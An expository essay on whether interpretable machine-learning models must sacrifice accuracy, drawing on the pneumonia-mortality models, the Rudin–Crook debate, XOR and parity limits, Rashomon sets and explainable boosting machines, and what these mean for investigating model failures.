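# The interpretability-accuracy tradeoff and its consequences for forensic analysis of deep neural networks

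## The claimed tradeoff and the questions asked after a failure

Machine learning builds predictive models by fitting them to data instead of having a programmer write the rules. A person can follow some of these models from input to output, but others, above all deep neural networks, contain too many interacting numbers for anyone to follow. The interpretability-accuracy tradeoff is the claim that the most accurate models are also the hardest to understand, so a model people can understand has to give up some accuracy. The claim matters most after a failure, when forensic analysis of a machine-learning system investigates what the system did, why it did it and what made it that way, with evidence that others can challenge. If the tradeoff is real, organisations that pick the most accurate model will tend to deploy the one whose failures are hardest to investigate.

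### The pneumonia models

In the 1990s researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs far less. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitted eight kinds of model, including a neural network, to the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. Another of the models came from a rule learner that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. This program searches the records for rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, then high risk" and keeps the set whose mistakes carry the smallest total penalty.

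One rule from this work predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than other patients to die from pneumonia. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, described the rule two decades later with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions would send asthma patients home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

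Caruana and colleagues reported that the neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients. They reasoned that a network trained on the same records must have learned the same pattern. This was an inference from the rules, stated as certain in the 2015 paper and only as probable in the 2017 talk. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about what else it had learned that the rules had missed. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team instead used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a single weight and adds up the results. This model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one number.

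They gave up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that the network had an AUC of 0.86 against logistic regression's 0.77 on one set of patients, but led by only about 0.02 on another. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The wider gap comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which compared 11 models trained on 1,601 patients and tested on 686. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but the rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network. Logistic regression had reached 0.828 with only 1,200 training patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of selecting its variables had caused the drop to 0.774.

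The useful measure is how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the best opaque one, given the same task, data and tuning effort. If the rules count as interpretable, this gap was about 0.01 in the 2005 study, and the often-cited gap of 0.09 mostly comes from comparison with a weak model. In the 1997 study, the error rates of all eight models were within 1% of each other.

A small loss of accuracy can still matter to patients, as the 2005 study argued. At one setting, its network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, whereas doctors had treated 280 at home. Each group had five bad outcomes. But at least 114 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so the comparison assumes they would have done as well at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma, for example. The 1997 study, whose records covered only inpatients, stated the same assumption openly,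 and Ambrosino and colleagues had warned about it even earlier.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger set of records with a newer kind of interpretable model. An additive model, or GAM, sums one learned curve per input, and their version also allows a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here each x is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve that anyone can plot. Log-odds are a rescaled probability, with 0 corresponding to 50% and −2.2 to about 10%. Adding 1 more than doubles the odds of dying. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of facts. The same paper also tested predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using almost 4,000 inputs. The opaque models used for comparison, random forests and LogitBoost, each combine many decision trees.

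| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On these two tasks, the additive model gives up little or no accuracy. Caruana and colleagues did not retest the 1990s network, but adding their "about 0.02" to logistic regression's score gives an estimate of roughly 0.86 for the network, about the same as the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, also reports that the network and the additive model are about equally accurate, but neither comparison involves a modern network.

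The additive model contained the asthma pattern too, as a visible curve that an expert could set to zero or redraw. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

### How a neural network computes and learns

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would amount to a linear model. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The 1997 pneumonia network had 63 inputs, a middle or "hidden" layer of eight units, and one output between 0 and 1, the estimated risk of death. It had about 600 weights. Deep networks have many hidden layers, and large language models have billions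 of weights.

Training sets the weights. The network produces an output for a training example, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The pneumonia team ran 20,000 passes through their data. The hidden layer comes to represent the inputs in whatever way helps the prediction, without anyone deciding what each hidden unit should stand for. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

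The pneumonia team could not read an asthma rule off their network because asthma entered all eight hidden units, mixed with 62 other values, and its effect on the output depended on those values. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that a trained network is hard to inspect and equally hard to modify with medical knowledge missing from the data.

### What "interpretable" means

An interpretable model is one whose designers have constrained its computation so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. An opaque model's full computation is available in principle, but nobody can follow it. Many authors call an opaque model a black box, but they also use the phrase for a model that its owner keeps secret. The two conditions are independent, since a company can hide a three-line rule and a laboratory can publish every weight of a network that nobody understands. "Black box" is clearer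 as a description of access, for cases where an investigator can see only a model's inputs and outputs.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced by a separate method after training. It is faithful if it describes the computation the model actually performed. An explanation can match the model's outputs closely without being faithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that used only those two could produce scores that an explanation based on race reproduces well.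 The explanation would still misdescribe the calculation. This argument does not settle whether COMPAS is fair.

"Interpretable" is itself a loose word. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three properties that people run together under it:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that someone can put into words.
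- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it settles on a single solution.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The smallest model in the 1997 study was simulatable. It used nine variables and ten parameters, and the team converted it into a form that doctors could use on paper. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 4,456 terms. Each has a meaning, but nobody could hold them all in mind, and the researchers presented the model one patient at a time, showing the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. Lipton concluded that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposable models can also be misread, because a weight that looks meaningful may change sign when someone adds a variable. In a linear model of flu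 risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

Anyone who claims that interpretability reduces accuracy therefore has to specify which property they mean by interpretability, because requiring a model to fit on a sheet of paper constrains it much more than requiring its terms to have names.

### The tradeoff asserted and denied

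The best-known statement of the tradeoff is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It gave deep learning as the example of high accuracy and decision trees as the example of easy explanation. The chart places families of methods between two axes, learning performance and explainability, but it illustrates a belief and contains no measurements. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) and *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of DARPA slides by Turek, both reprinted the chart and called it "notional".

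Rudin objected that the chart's axes have no units and that no dataset lies behind its points. She argued that a fair version could not compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, but limited the strongest form of her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of prior arrests. She wrote that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it has been properly prepared.

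Rudin also argued that interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading their models, spotting errors in the data and reprocessing it. Similarly, the odd shape of the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals' data had coded every normal value as zero. For images, Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains, and claimed only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing those gains.

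Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) replied in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that this picture is "incomplete and misleading". They argued that success in image recognition and language depends on patterns that are numerous, non-linear and spread over many inputs. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily, yet decades of attempts to define the features they use in terms of pixels or word fragments produced weaker systems than networks that learned their own features. Crook and colleagues also doubted Rudin's more general argument that when many models perform almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. They added development time to the tradeoff, because an accurate interpretable model may exist but take longer to find than a project allows, while the same effort spent studying an opaque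 model might yield a good explanation of it.

The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Rudin denies that the tradeoff holds everywhere, while Crook and colleagues argue that it holds for *some* real tasks. Both can be right if the tradeoff is absent for tables but present for raw images and text. They disagree about whether enough work would close the gap for images and text too. The reply shows that researchers had not found interpretable models that match deep networks on those tasks, which is weaker than showing that none exist.

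### Three questions for an investigator

Suppose the hospitals had used the pneumonia network, and a patient with asthma whom it scored as low risk had gone home and died. An investigator would need to answer three questions, each of which requires something different of the model.

*Did the system cause the death?* An interpretable model has little advantage here, because most of the answer lies outside the model. The investigator has to learn whether the doctor saw the score, whether the doctor would have admitted the patient without it, and whether hospital treatment would have saved the patient's life. If everyone ignored the score, it didn't cause the death, even if it was wrong. The investigator therefore needs a record of the score, the version of the model that produced it, and what people did afterward.

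*What in the input and the computation produced the low score?* The input may be wrong. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If the entries are correct, the investigator needs the exact input and the exact model. With the additive model, the investigator can read how the score was produced, because it is a sum in which asthma is one term. The list of terms is a faithful explanation because it is the computation itself. With the network, the investigator could change the asthma entry from yes to no and run it again, without access to its weights or activations. This would show whether this patient's score depended on asthma, but not how the hidden units combined asthma with everything else, or which other patients the same combination affects. To find that out, the investigator needs the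 weights and activations, and a way to check that an explanation built from them is faithful.

Reading a model, however clear it is, does not reveal what in training made it that way. The additive model shows asthma as protective but contains nothing about intensive care. Caruana and colleagues say that their model is not causal and that human experts have to work out the reasons behind its terms. They suspected that chronic lung disease and chest pain looked protective for the same reason as asthma, but confirming this would have taken further investigation. So an investigator needs the training data and knowledge of how it was produced, and preferably the means to retrain the model on altered data and see whether the pattern goes away. Lipton's algorithmic transparency makes the retrained model easier to interpret. When training has a single solution, the retrained model differs from the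 original only because the data differ, whereas a network can also differ because training started from other random weights.

The answer may also be that nothing went wrong in training. Caruana said in the 2017 talk that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally get. The same asthma term becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. In the pneumonia project, somebody caught this before any patient was at risk because they could read the rule and see that it made no medical sense.

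## When an understandable form must cost accuracy

On the pneumonia records, an additive model did about as well as the opaque models. Whether to expect the same elsewhere depends on what the tradeoff means, and people use the word for three different situations:

- No interpretable model computes a function as accurate as the best opaque model's.
- Such a model exists, but nobody can find it with the data and computing power available.
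- Someone could find it, but current methods or habits miss it.

The tradeoff is fundamental in the strict sense only if no model is both interpretable and accurate. If one exists, researchers may be able to find it with more data, faster computers, better algorithms or a change of habits. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), an analysis of tradeoffs in machine learning, uses this strict sense and calls the lost accuracy the "price" of interpretability.

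Nobody has a mathematical definition of a model that a person can follow, so theorists pick a specific form, such as an additive model or a short decision tree, and ask what that form cannot compute.

### Exclusive-or and parity

Imagine a staircase light with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function exclusive-or. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and a model has to predict the light. Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. An additive model's score, where 0 again means a probability of 50%, is:

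s(x₁, x₂) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)

Flexible curves don't help here. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) points out that when each input takes only two values, a straight line can join them, so any additive model is equivalent to a linear one.

The equation s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1) holds for any choice of curves, because each side contains b twice and every value of every curve once. To get all four cases right with a threshold, both scores on the left would have to be above it and both scores on the right at or below it. The left side would then be larger, which contradicts the equation. The score x₁ + x₂ with a threshold of ½ gets three of the four cases right and is wrong only when both switches are up.

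Training usually minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Each score leans towards the correct answer by some amount, which is negative if it leans towards the wrong one. By the same equation, these amounts add up to zero over the four cases. A lean in the wrong direction adds more log loss than an equal lean in the right direction removes, so the average loss is lowest when no score leans either way, and the trained model predicts 50% in every case.

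Adding one term for the pair of switches fixes this. The score c(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½), where c is a large positive number, is c/2 when the switches differ and −c/2 when they match.

| x₁ | x₂ | Light | Additive, trained on log loss | Additive score above ½ | With one pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 50% | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | on | 50% | on | on |
| 1 | 0 | on | 50% | on | on |
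| 1 | 1 | off | 50% | on (wrong) | off |

The repaired model is still easy to read, since the pair term is a table with four entries. The loss of accuracy therefore came from requiring a purely additive form, and a slightly richer interpretable form removes it.

Most interactions reduce an additive model's accuracy less than exclusive-or does. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that "and" and "or" each consist of separate effects of the two inputs plus an exclusive-or part. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when their switches are up and 0 otherwise, "both switches are up" equals half of (x₁ + x₂ minus exclusive-or). When each switch is independently up half the time, the separate effects account for two-thirds of the variance in "and" but none of the variance in exclusive-or. Adding x₁ and x₂ and applying a threshold of 1½ classifies every case of "and" correctly.

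Parity extends the example to k inputs: the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any single input flips the answer, but a term that leaves that input out does not change. Every term with fewer than k inputs therefore pushes the prediction toward the wrong answer as much as toward the right one. Minimizing log loss again makes a model built from such terms predict 50% for every combination of inputs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) finds that with three inputs, every pairwise term is exactly zero and the whole signal is in the three-way term.

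Adding terms with more inputs soon becomes impractical. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, and a term for k two-valued inputs needs a table of 2ᵏ entries. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives this growth as the reason additive models commonly stop at pairs, to keep them readable and the computation manageable.

Parity is weaker evidence for a general tradeoff than it looks. Anyone can follow its short description, which is to count the ones and check whether the total is odd. Parity is also notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, as *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes, and an understandable model sacrifices no accuracy if the opaque model fails as well.

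Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. For any target function and any suitably simple family of tests, they proved that exactly one of these statements is true:

- For some distributions of the data, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the target.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but no limit on their depth, given the accuracy wanted, holds for all distributions.
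- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

Deciding whether a point lies inside a ball can fall under any of the three cases. A decision tree can do it if its tests can split space along any plane, but not if each test looks at only one coordinate. With planes, Bressan and colleagues expect the tree to grow as the data concentrate near the ball's surface. If there is a gap around the surface that contains no data, the boundary of a many-sided solid fits within it, and a tree of fixed depth can describe that solid.

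For a given target, either some fixed depth suffices or no guarantee on depth is possible. This is quite unlike the smooth curve that people often draw between accuracy and simplicity. But a tree of fixed depth can still be far too large for a person to read. A tree that tests one bit at a time computes the parity of 30 bits exactly at depth 30, but it has more than a billion leaves. The theorem also covers only whether a tree exists, not how much data or computation it takes to find one.

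### What a restriction costs and what it saves

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues that interpretable models have a "fundamental 'cost'" in expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. Any restriction on a model's form narrows this range, but a wider range improves accuracy only if the task requires the extra functions and the data are good enough to identify the right one.

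Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, made this precise without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort the models in a class H into interpretable and not, which gives a smaller class H_I inside H. For either class, the error of the model that training produces has two parts:

error of the trained model = error of the best model in the class + extra error from learning with limited data

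The first term, the approximation error, cannot fall when the class shrinks from H to H_I, because every model in H_I is also in H. The second, the estimation error, arises because training picks the model that looks best on a finite sample, and some models look good by luck. This is less likely with fewer models to choose from, so the restriction can reduce the estimation error. Requiring interpretability lowers accuracy when the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, and improves accuracy when it rises by less.

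Suppose the best opaque model has an error of 10% and the best interpretable model has an error of 12%, but limited data add 6 points to the opaque model's error and 2 to the interpretable model's. The interpretable model then has the lower error, 14% against 16%. Standard bounds on estimation error shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. If the actual errors do the same, ten times as much data reduces the additions to about 1.9 and 0.6 points, and the opaque model has the lower error, 11.9% against 12.6%.

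The bounds depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. When there are far more examples than that, the larger class already has a small estimation error, and restricting it reduces the error only slightly. The bounds describe the worst case, though, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that a particular trained model may do much better, so a large class does not necessarily produce models that learn badly.

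Their account covers a fixed dataset and assumes that models are classified as interpretable or not without reference to the training examples. Because the dataset is fixed, the account leaves out gains from correcting the data, as in Rudin's project on New York's electrical grid. Within those limits, it explains how some studies can find that interpretability lowers accuracy and others that it raises accuracy, without either being wrong.

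### A readable model that nobody can find

Dziugaite and colleagues also give an example in which a readable model is perfectly accurate but too hard to find. The model is a rule built from three alternatives, such as "high risk if (A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)", where each alternative may combine any of n yes-or-no inputs. Even if some rule of this kind fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule in this form in time that grows only polynomially with n, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most specialists doubt.

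The task becomes feasible if the answer may take another form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions joined by "and", where each condition has the form "u or v or w" and takes one item from each alternative. A program can create a new variable for every possible triple and quickly learn which ones belong in the list. With 100 inputs, there are 8 million such variables. The resulting list can be accurate but far too long to read, and guaranteeing its accuracy requires more data, in an amount that grows with n³ instead of n, where n is the number of inputs.

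Both forms have zero approximation error here, so the only obstacle is search. Milder versions of this obstacle are common in practice. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that a method for building optimal sparse trees needed up to two orders of magnitude more computing time than ordinary tree building. As Rudin stressed, a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable on a particular dataset.

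### Breiman and Hoadley

An early version of the dispute was about whether people were comparing the right models. In a 2001 essay on two cultures of statistical modelling, Leo Breiman, the statistician who co-developed the decision-tree algorithm CART and invented random forests, wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. The essay also introduced the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit one dataset about equally well. Breiman named it after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

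*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reconstructs the reply by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics of the applicant performed the same on test data. He then tried adding interactions through small adjustments for overlapping groups of applicants, but nothing beat the single scorecard, which he began to call the "Fat Scorecard". It also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier built on the same data. Hoadley concluded that accuracy was possible without the Occam dilemma, for example by using medium-sized trees with an additive model in each leaf.

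Breiman answered that the Fair, Isaac algorithm was an exception. Rudin replies that it is the norm, and that Breiman had compared opaque models with interpretable ones that were too weak. A linear model can only show risk rising or falling in a straight line with age, while an additive model can show it falling and then leveling off. CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall. The B that Breiman gave it for prediction applied only to that algorithm, and better trees may have existed that no computer of the time could find.

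Hoadley's account is one practitioner's report on one company's data, and Rudin, who retells it, is a participant in the same argument. The account does not show whether Fair, Isaac was typical. But the objection to Breiman's inference is sound. CART could have produced poor results because no good tree exists or because it failed to find one, and Breiman could not determine which from his comparison.

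### Many good models, and the effect of noise

Breiman had described both the Rashomon effect and the Occam dilemma without considering that one might weaken the other. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, developed this idea. They define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as every model whose training error is close to the lowest in the class:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

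Here L̂ is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest such error, and θ is a small margin, such as 0.01. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set. If many models are nearly as good as the best, a simple one may be among them.

To turn "may" into a probability, they imagine that the simple models are a random sample from a larger class. If the larger class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly the best on new data, a sample of 526 is enough to make their guarantee hold with 99% probability. If 5% are that good, 104 will do. The guarantee limits how much worse the best simple model can look:

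L̂(best simple model) ≤ L(best complex model) + γ + b√(log(1/ε) / 2n)

L is the error on new data, γ is the margin that defines "nearly the best", b is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of examples. ε is the probability that this bound fails once the sample contains a good simple model. With n = 10,000, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. When the simple class is small, a matching lower limit keeps the training error from being misleadingly low.

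The researchers acknowledge that interpretable models are not a random sample. There is also no direct way to check whether a simple model is nearly the best on new data. Instead of random sampling, another of their theorems assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that small changes in a model's predictions cause only small changes in its loss. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as it has good models spaced more than 2δ apart.

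This argument depends mostly on the condition that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. That condition fails for exclusive-or. A thousand different networks might all compute the function perfectly, but the closest additive model would still predict 50% everywhere. Crook and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that a large number of good models is enough by itself, since the simple models must also be able to approximate the complex ones.

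Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, then asked why so many tables seem to have large Rashomon sets. They trace a path from noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the model has to predict:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. If a model is wrong with probability p, the variance of its error on a single case is p(1 − p). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, this is 0.048. If chance flips 20% of the labels, the model appears wrong 23% of the time and the variance rises to 0.177.
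2. Higher variance loosens the bound on the gap between training error and error on new data.
3. The analyst sees the gap in validation tests and moves to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one. For trees, the researchers proved this under two further conditions: the leaves of good trees must classify clearly more points correctly than incorrectly, and the data must contain enough features that are useless for prediction.

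They checked the last step by computing Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as the trees grew deeper or the linear models used more inputs. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average as they added noise. They say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and that most of the analysis counts each prediction as either right or wrong.

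The simpler models that analysts choose for noisy data are not necessarily readable. An analyst can respond to noise by using fewer trees in a boosted model, and Semenova and colleagues found that the best number of trees does fall as noise increases. But the model may still have far too many trees for anyone to follow. The argument explains what Hoadley saw and gives an analyst with noisy data good reason to look for an interpretable model that is nearly as accurate, but it does not guarantee that the analyst will find one.

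### The price in specialist work

Even when an accurate interpretable model probably exists, it can be hard to build. Rudin wrote that this can take considerable computation and knowledge of the subject. Experts in the field have to decide what form of model they could read and which features make sense in it. A program then has to solve a constrained problem, such as minimising the share of wrong answers plus a penalty λ for each condition in the model. With λ = 0.01, it adds a condition only if that removes at least one percentage point of error. Training an opaque model and attaching a post-hoc explanation is usually easier.

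Many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models. Rudin added that researchers are taught deep learning but not interpretable modelling, that software toolkits offer little support for it, and that people who believe in the tradeoff stop trying. She considered the extra effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, recast the interpretability-accuracy tradeoff as one between interpretability and efficiency, where efficiency depends on the specialist work needed to set up the model. They report that physicists disagree about whether greater interpretability also reduces accuracy. Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, writing about the Large Hadron Collider, said to expect this tradeoff with accuracy in general when using neural networks, while other studies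 found none in particular cases.

Crook and colleagues pointed out that the extra work needed to find an accurate interpretable model leads to a loss of accuracy if a project ends before anyone has found one. This loss is real for the team, but better tools and training would reduce it, so it does not support the claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict in principle.

### Pixels and words

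Most of the arguments against a tradeoff rely on conditions that tables often meet and that images and text often do not.

Low noise is one condition under which requiring an understandable model may reduce accuracy. Rudin separates noisy problems, such as whether someone will commit another crime, from problems where the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She says the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Low noise also changes the balance between approximation and estimation error. When the best opaque model makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square root, which may eliminate the advantage of a smaller model class.

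Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. Rudin counts language among the tasks without noise, which fits deciding whether a text is about football but fits next-word prediction less well, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. Large networks still predict the next word very well. The amount of data probably matters here. With enormous collections of text, estimation error is already small, so restricting the model can reduce it only a little, even if the outcome is noisy.

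The condition that simple models can imitate complex ones fails more clearly, at least for additive models and small trees that work directly on pixels. Unlike a column for age, which means the same thing for every patient, a pixel's brightness means almost nothing without its neighbours. If a chair moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixel values change but the correct label stays the same. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion possible pairs of pixels, and recognising a chair depends on much larger groups than pairs. The same is true of text, where "not" can reverse the meaning of a word much later in the sentence.

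A designer can avoid raw pixels by first converting the image into named concepts, such as "round" or "striped", and predicting only from those. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe what this can cost in terms of information:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

I(Y; Z) is the information that the raw input Z carries about the answer Y. The concepts C are computed from Z, so they cannot carry more information about Y than Z does, and they carry less if the list of concepts leaves out something useful. The prediction Ŷ loses more if the readable formula that combines the concepts is too simple. For a fixed list of concepts and a fixed type of formula, this loss is fundamental in the strict sense that better training cannot remove it.

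Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tradeoff is "an artefact of model design". They recover the missing information by adding a second component, the residual, which receives the raw input. They train the readable part separately so that the residual cannot affect it, and switching the residual off restores the readable model. But the residual may be an opaque network. If it is, nobody can follow part of the computation while the residual is on, and switching it off loses the recovered accuracy. If the residual caused a failure, the investigator would again have to explain an opaque model.

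A longer list of concepts or a richer formula would reduce the loss of accuracy without any residual, but no theorem establishes how far this can go before people can no longer read the model. The impossibility proofs cover only additive models, trees built from given tests, and fixed lists of concepts. Proving that every interpretable model must lose accuracy on images or language would first require defining all the forms a person could follow, and nobody has done that.

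## Measuring the cost on tabular data

Several large studies have measured how close interpretable models come to opaque ones in accuracy on tabular data, the setting that most favours interpretable models. Most of these studies include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which fits the kind of additive model with pair terms that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records.

### How an EBM makes a prediction

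Boosting means adding up many small corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. An EBM does this one input at a time:

1. The program divides the range of each input into narrow intervals and starts with every curve flat at zero. The model now gives everyone the same prediction, the average for the training data.
2. It takes one input, such as age, and fits a very small decision tree to the current errors, using only that input. If more patients over 75 died than the model predicts, the tree raises the score for those ages.
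3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output, such as 1%, to the age curve and moves on to the next input.
4. After the last input it returns to the first. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times, until the error on held-out data stops falling.
5. It then freezes the curves, estimates which pairs of inputs would remove the most remaining error, and fits a small table for each of the best pairs in the same way.

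Every tree in the main stage uses a single input, so all the trees for age add up to one curve. LightGBM, a popular opaque model, also adds up small trees, but each of its trees can combine many inputs, so the result does not separate into one curve per input.

Suppose an EBM for pneumonia deaths assesses an 82-year-old with asthma. These numbers are invented:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds of death |
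|---|---|
| Starting value for every patient | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.90 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.55 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Age and heart rate together | +0.15 |
| All remaining terms | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.80 |

Log-odds of −0.80 correspond to a risk of 31%. Without the asthma term, the log-odds would be −0.50 and the risk 38%, so an investigator can find that term's effect on this prediction with a single subtraction.

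When two inputs carry the same information, the program tends to divide their shared effect between their curves because it alternates between inputs in tiny steps. If another column closely tracks age, someone who reads only the age curve may then underestimate how much the model relies on age.

### What a fair comparison requires

To measure the accuracy gap between the best interpretable model and the best opaque one, researchers need to use the same data splits for both and tune them equally. They also need to report the size and uncertainty of the gap and test both models on data that differ from the training data.

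Identical splits give both models the same training rows and the same test rows. Suppose researchers test two models, each wrong about 10% of the time, on separate samples of 1,000 cases. Chance alone can easily make their error rates differ by 2.6 percentage points, which is more than many of the gaps in dispute. On a shared sample of 1,000, only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the opaque model alone is right on 25 cases and the interpretable model alone on 15, the gap is 1.0 point, give or take 1.2. Researchers must also choose each model's settings without looking at the test rows. Otherwise, the model with more settings to try, often the opaque one, has more chances to fit those rows by luck.

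Unequal tuning can favour either side of a comparison. The researchers who introduced IGANN, a neural network that learns an additive model, found that it could beat the EBM. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues often found the reverse in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They attribute the difference to the earlier tuning, which set the EBM's number of pair terms to zero. Rudin objected to comparing an old tree algorithm with a modern network, which puts interpretable models at a similar disadvantage.

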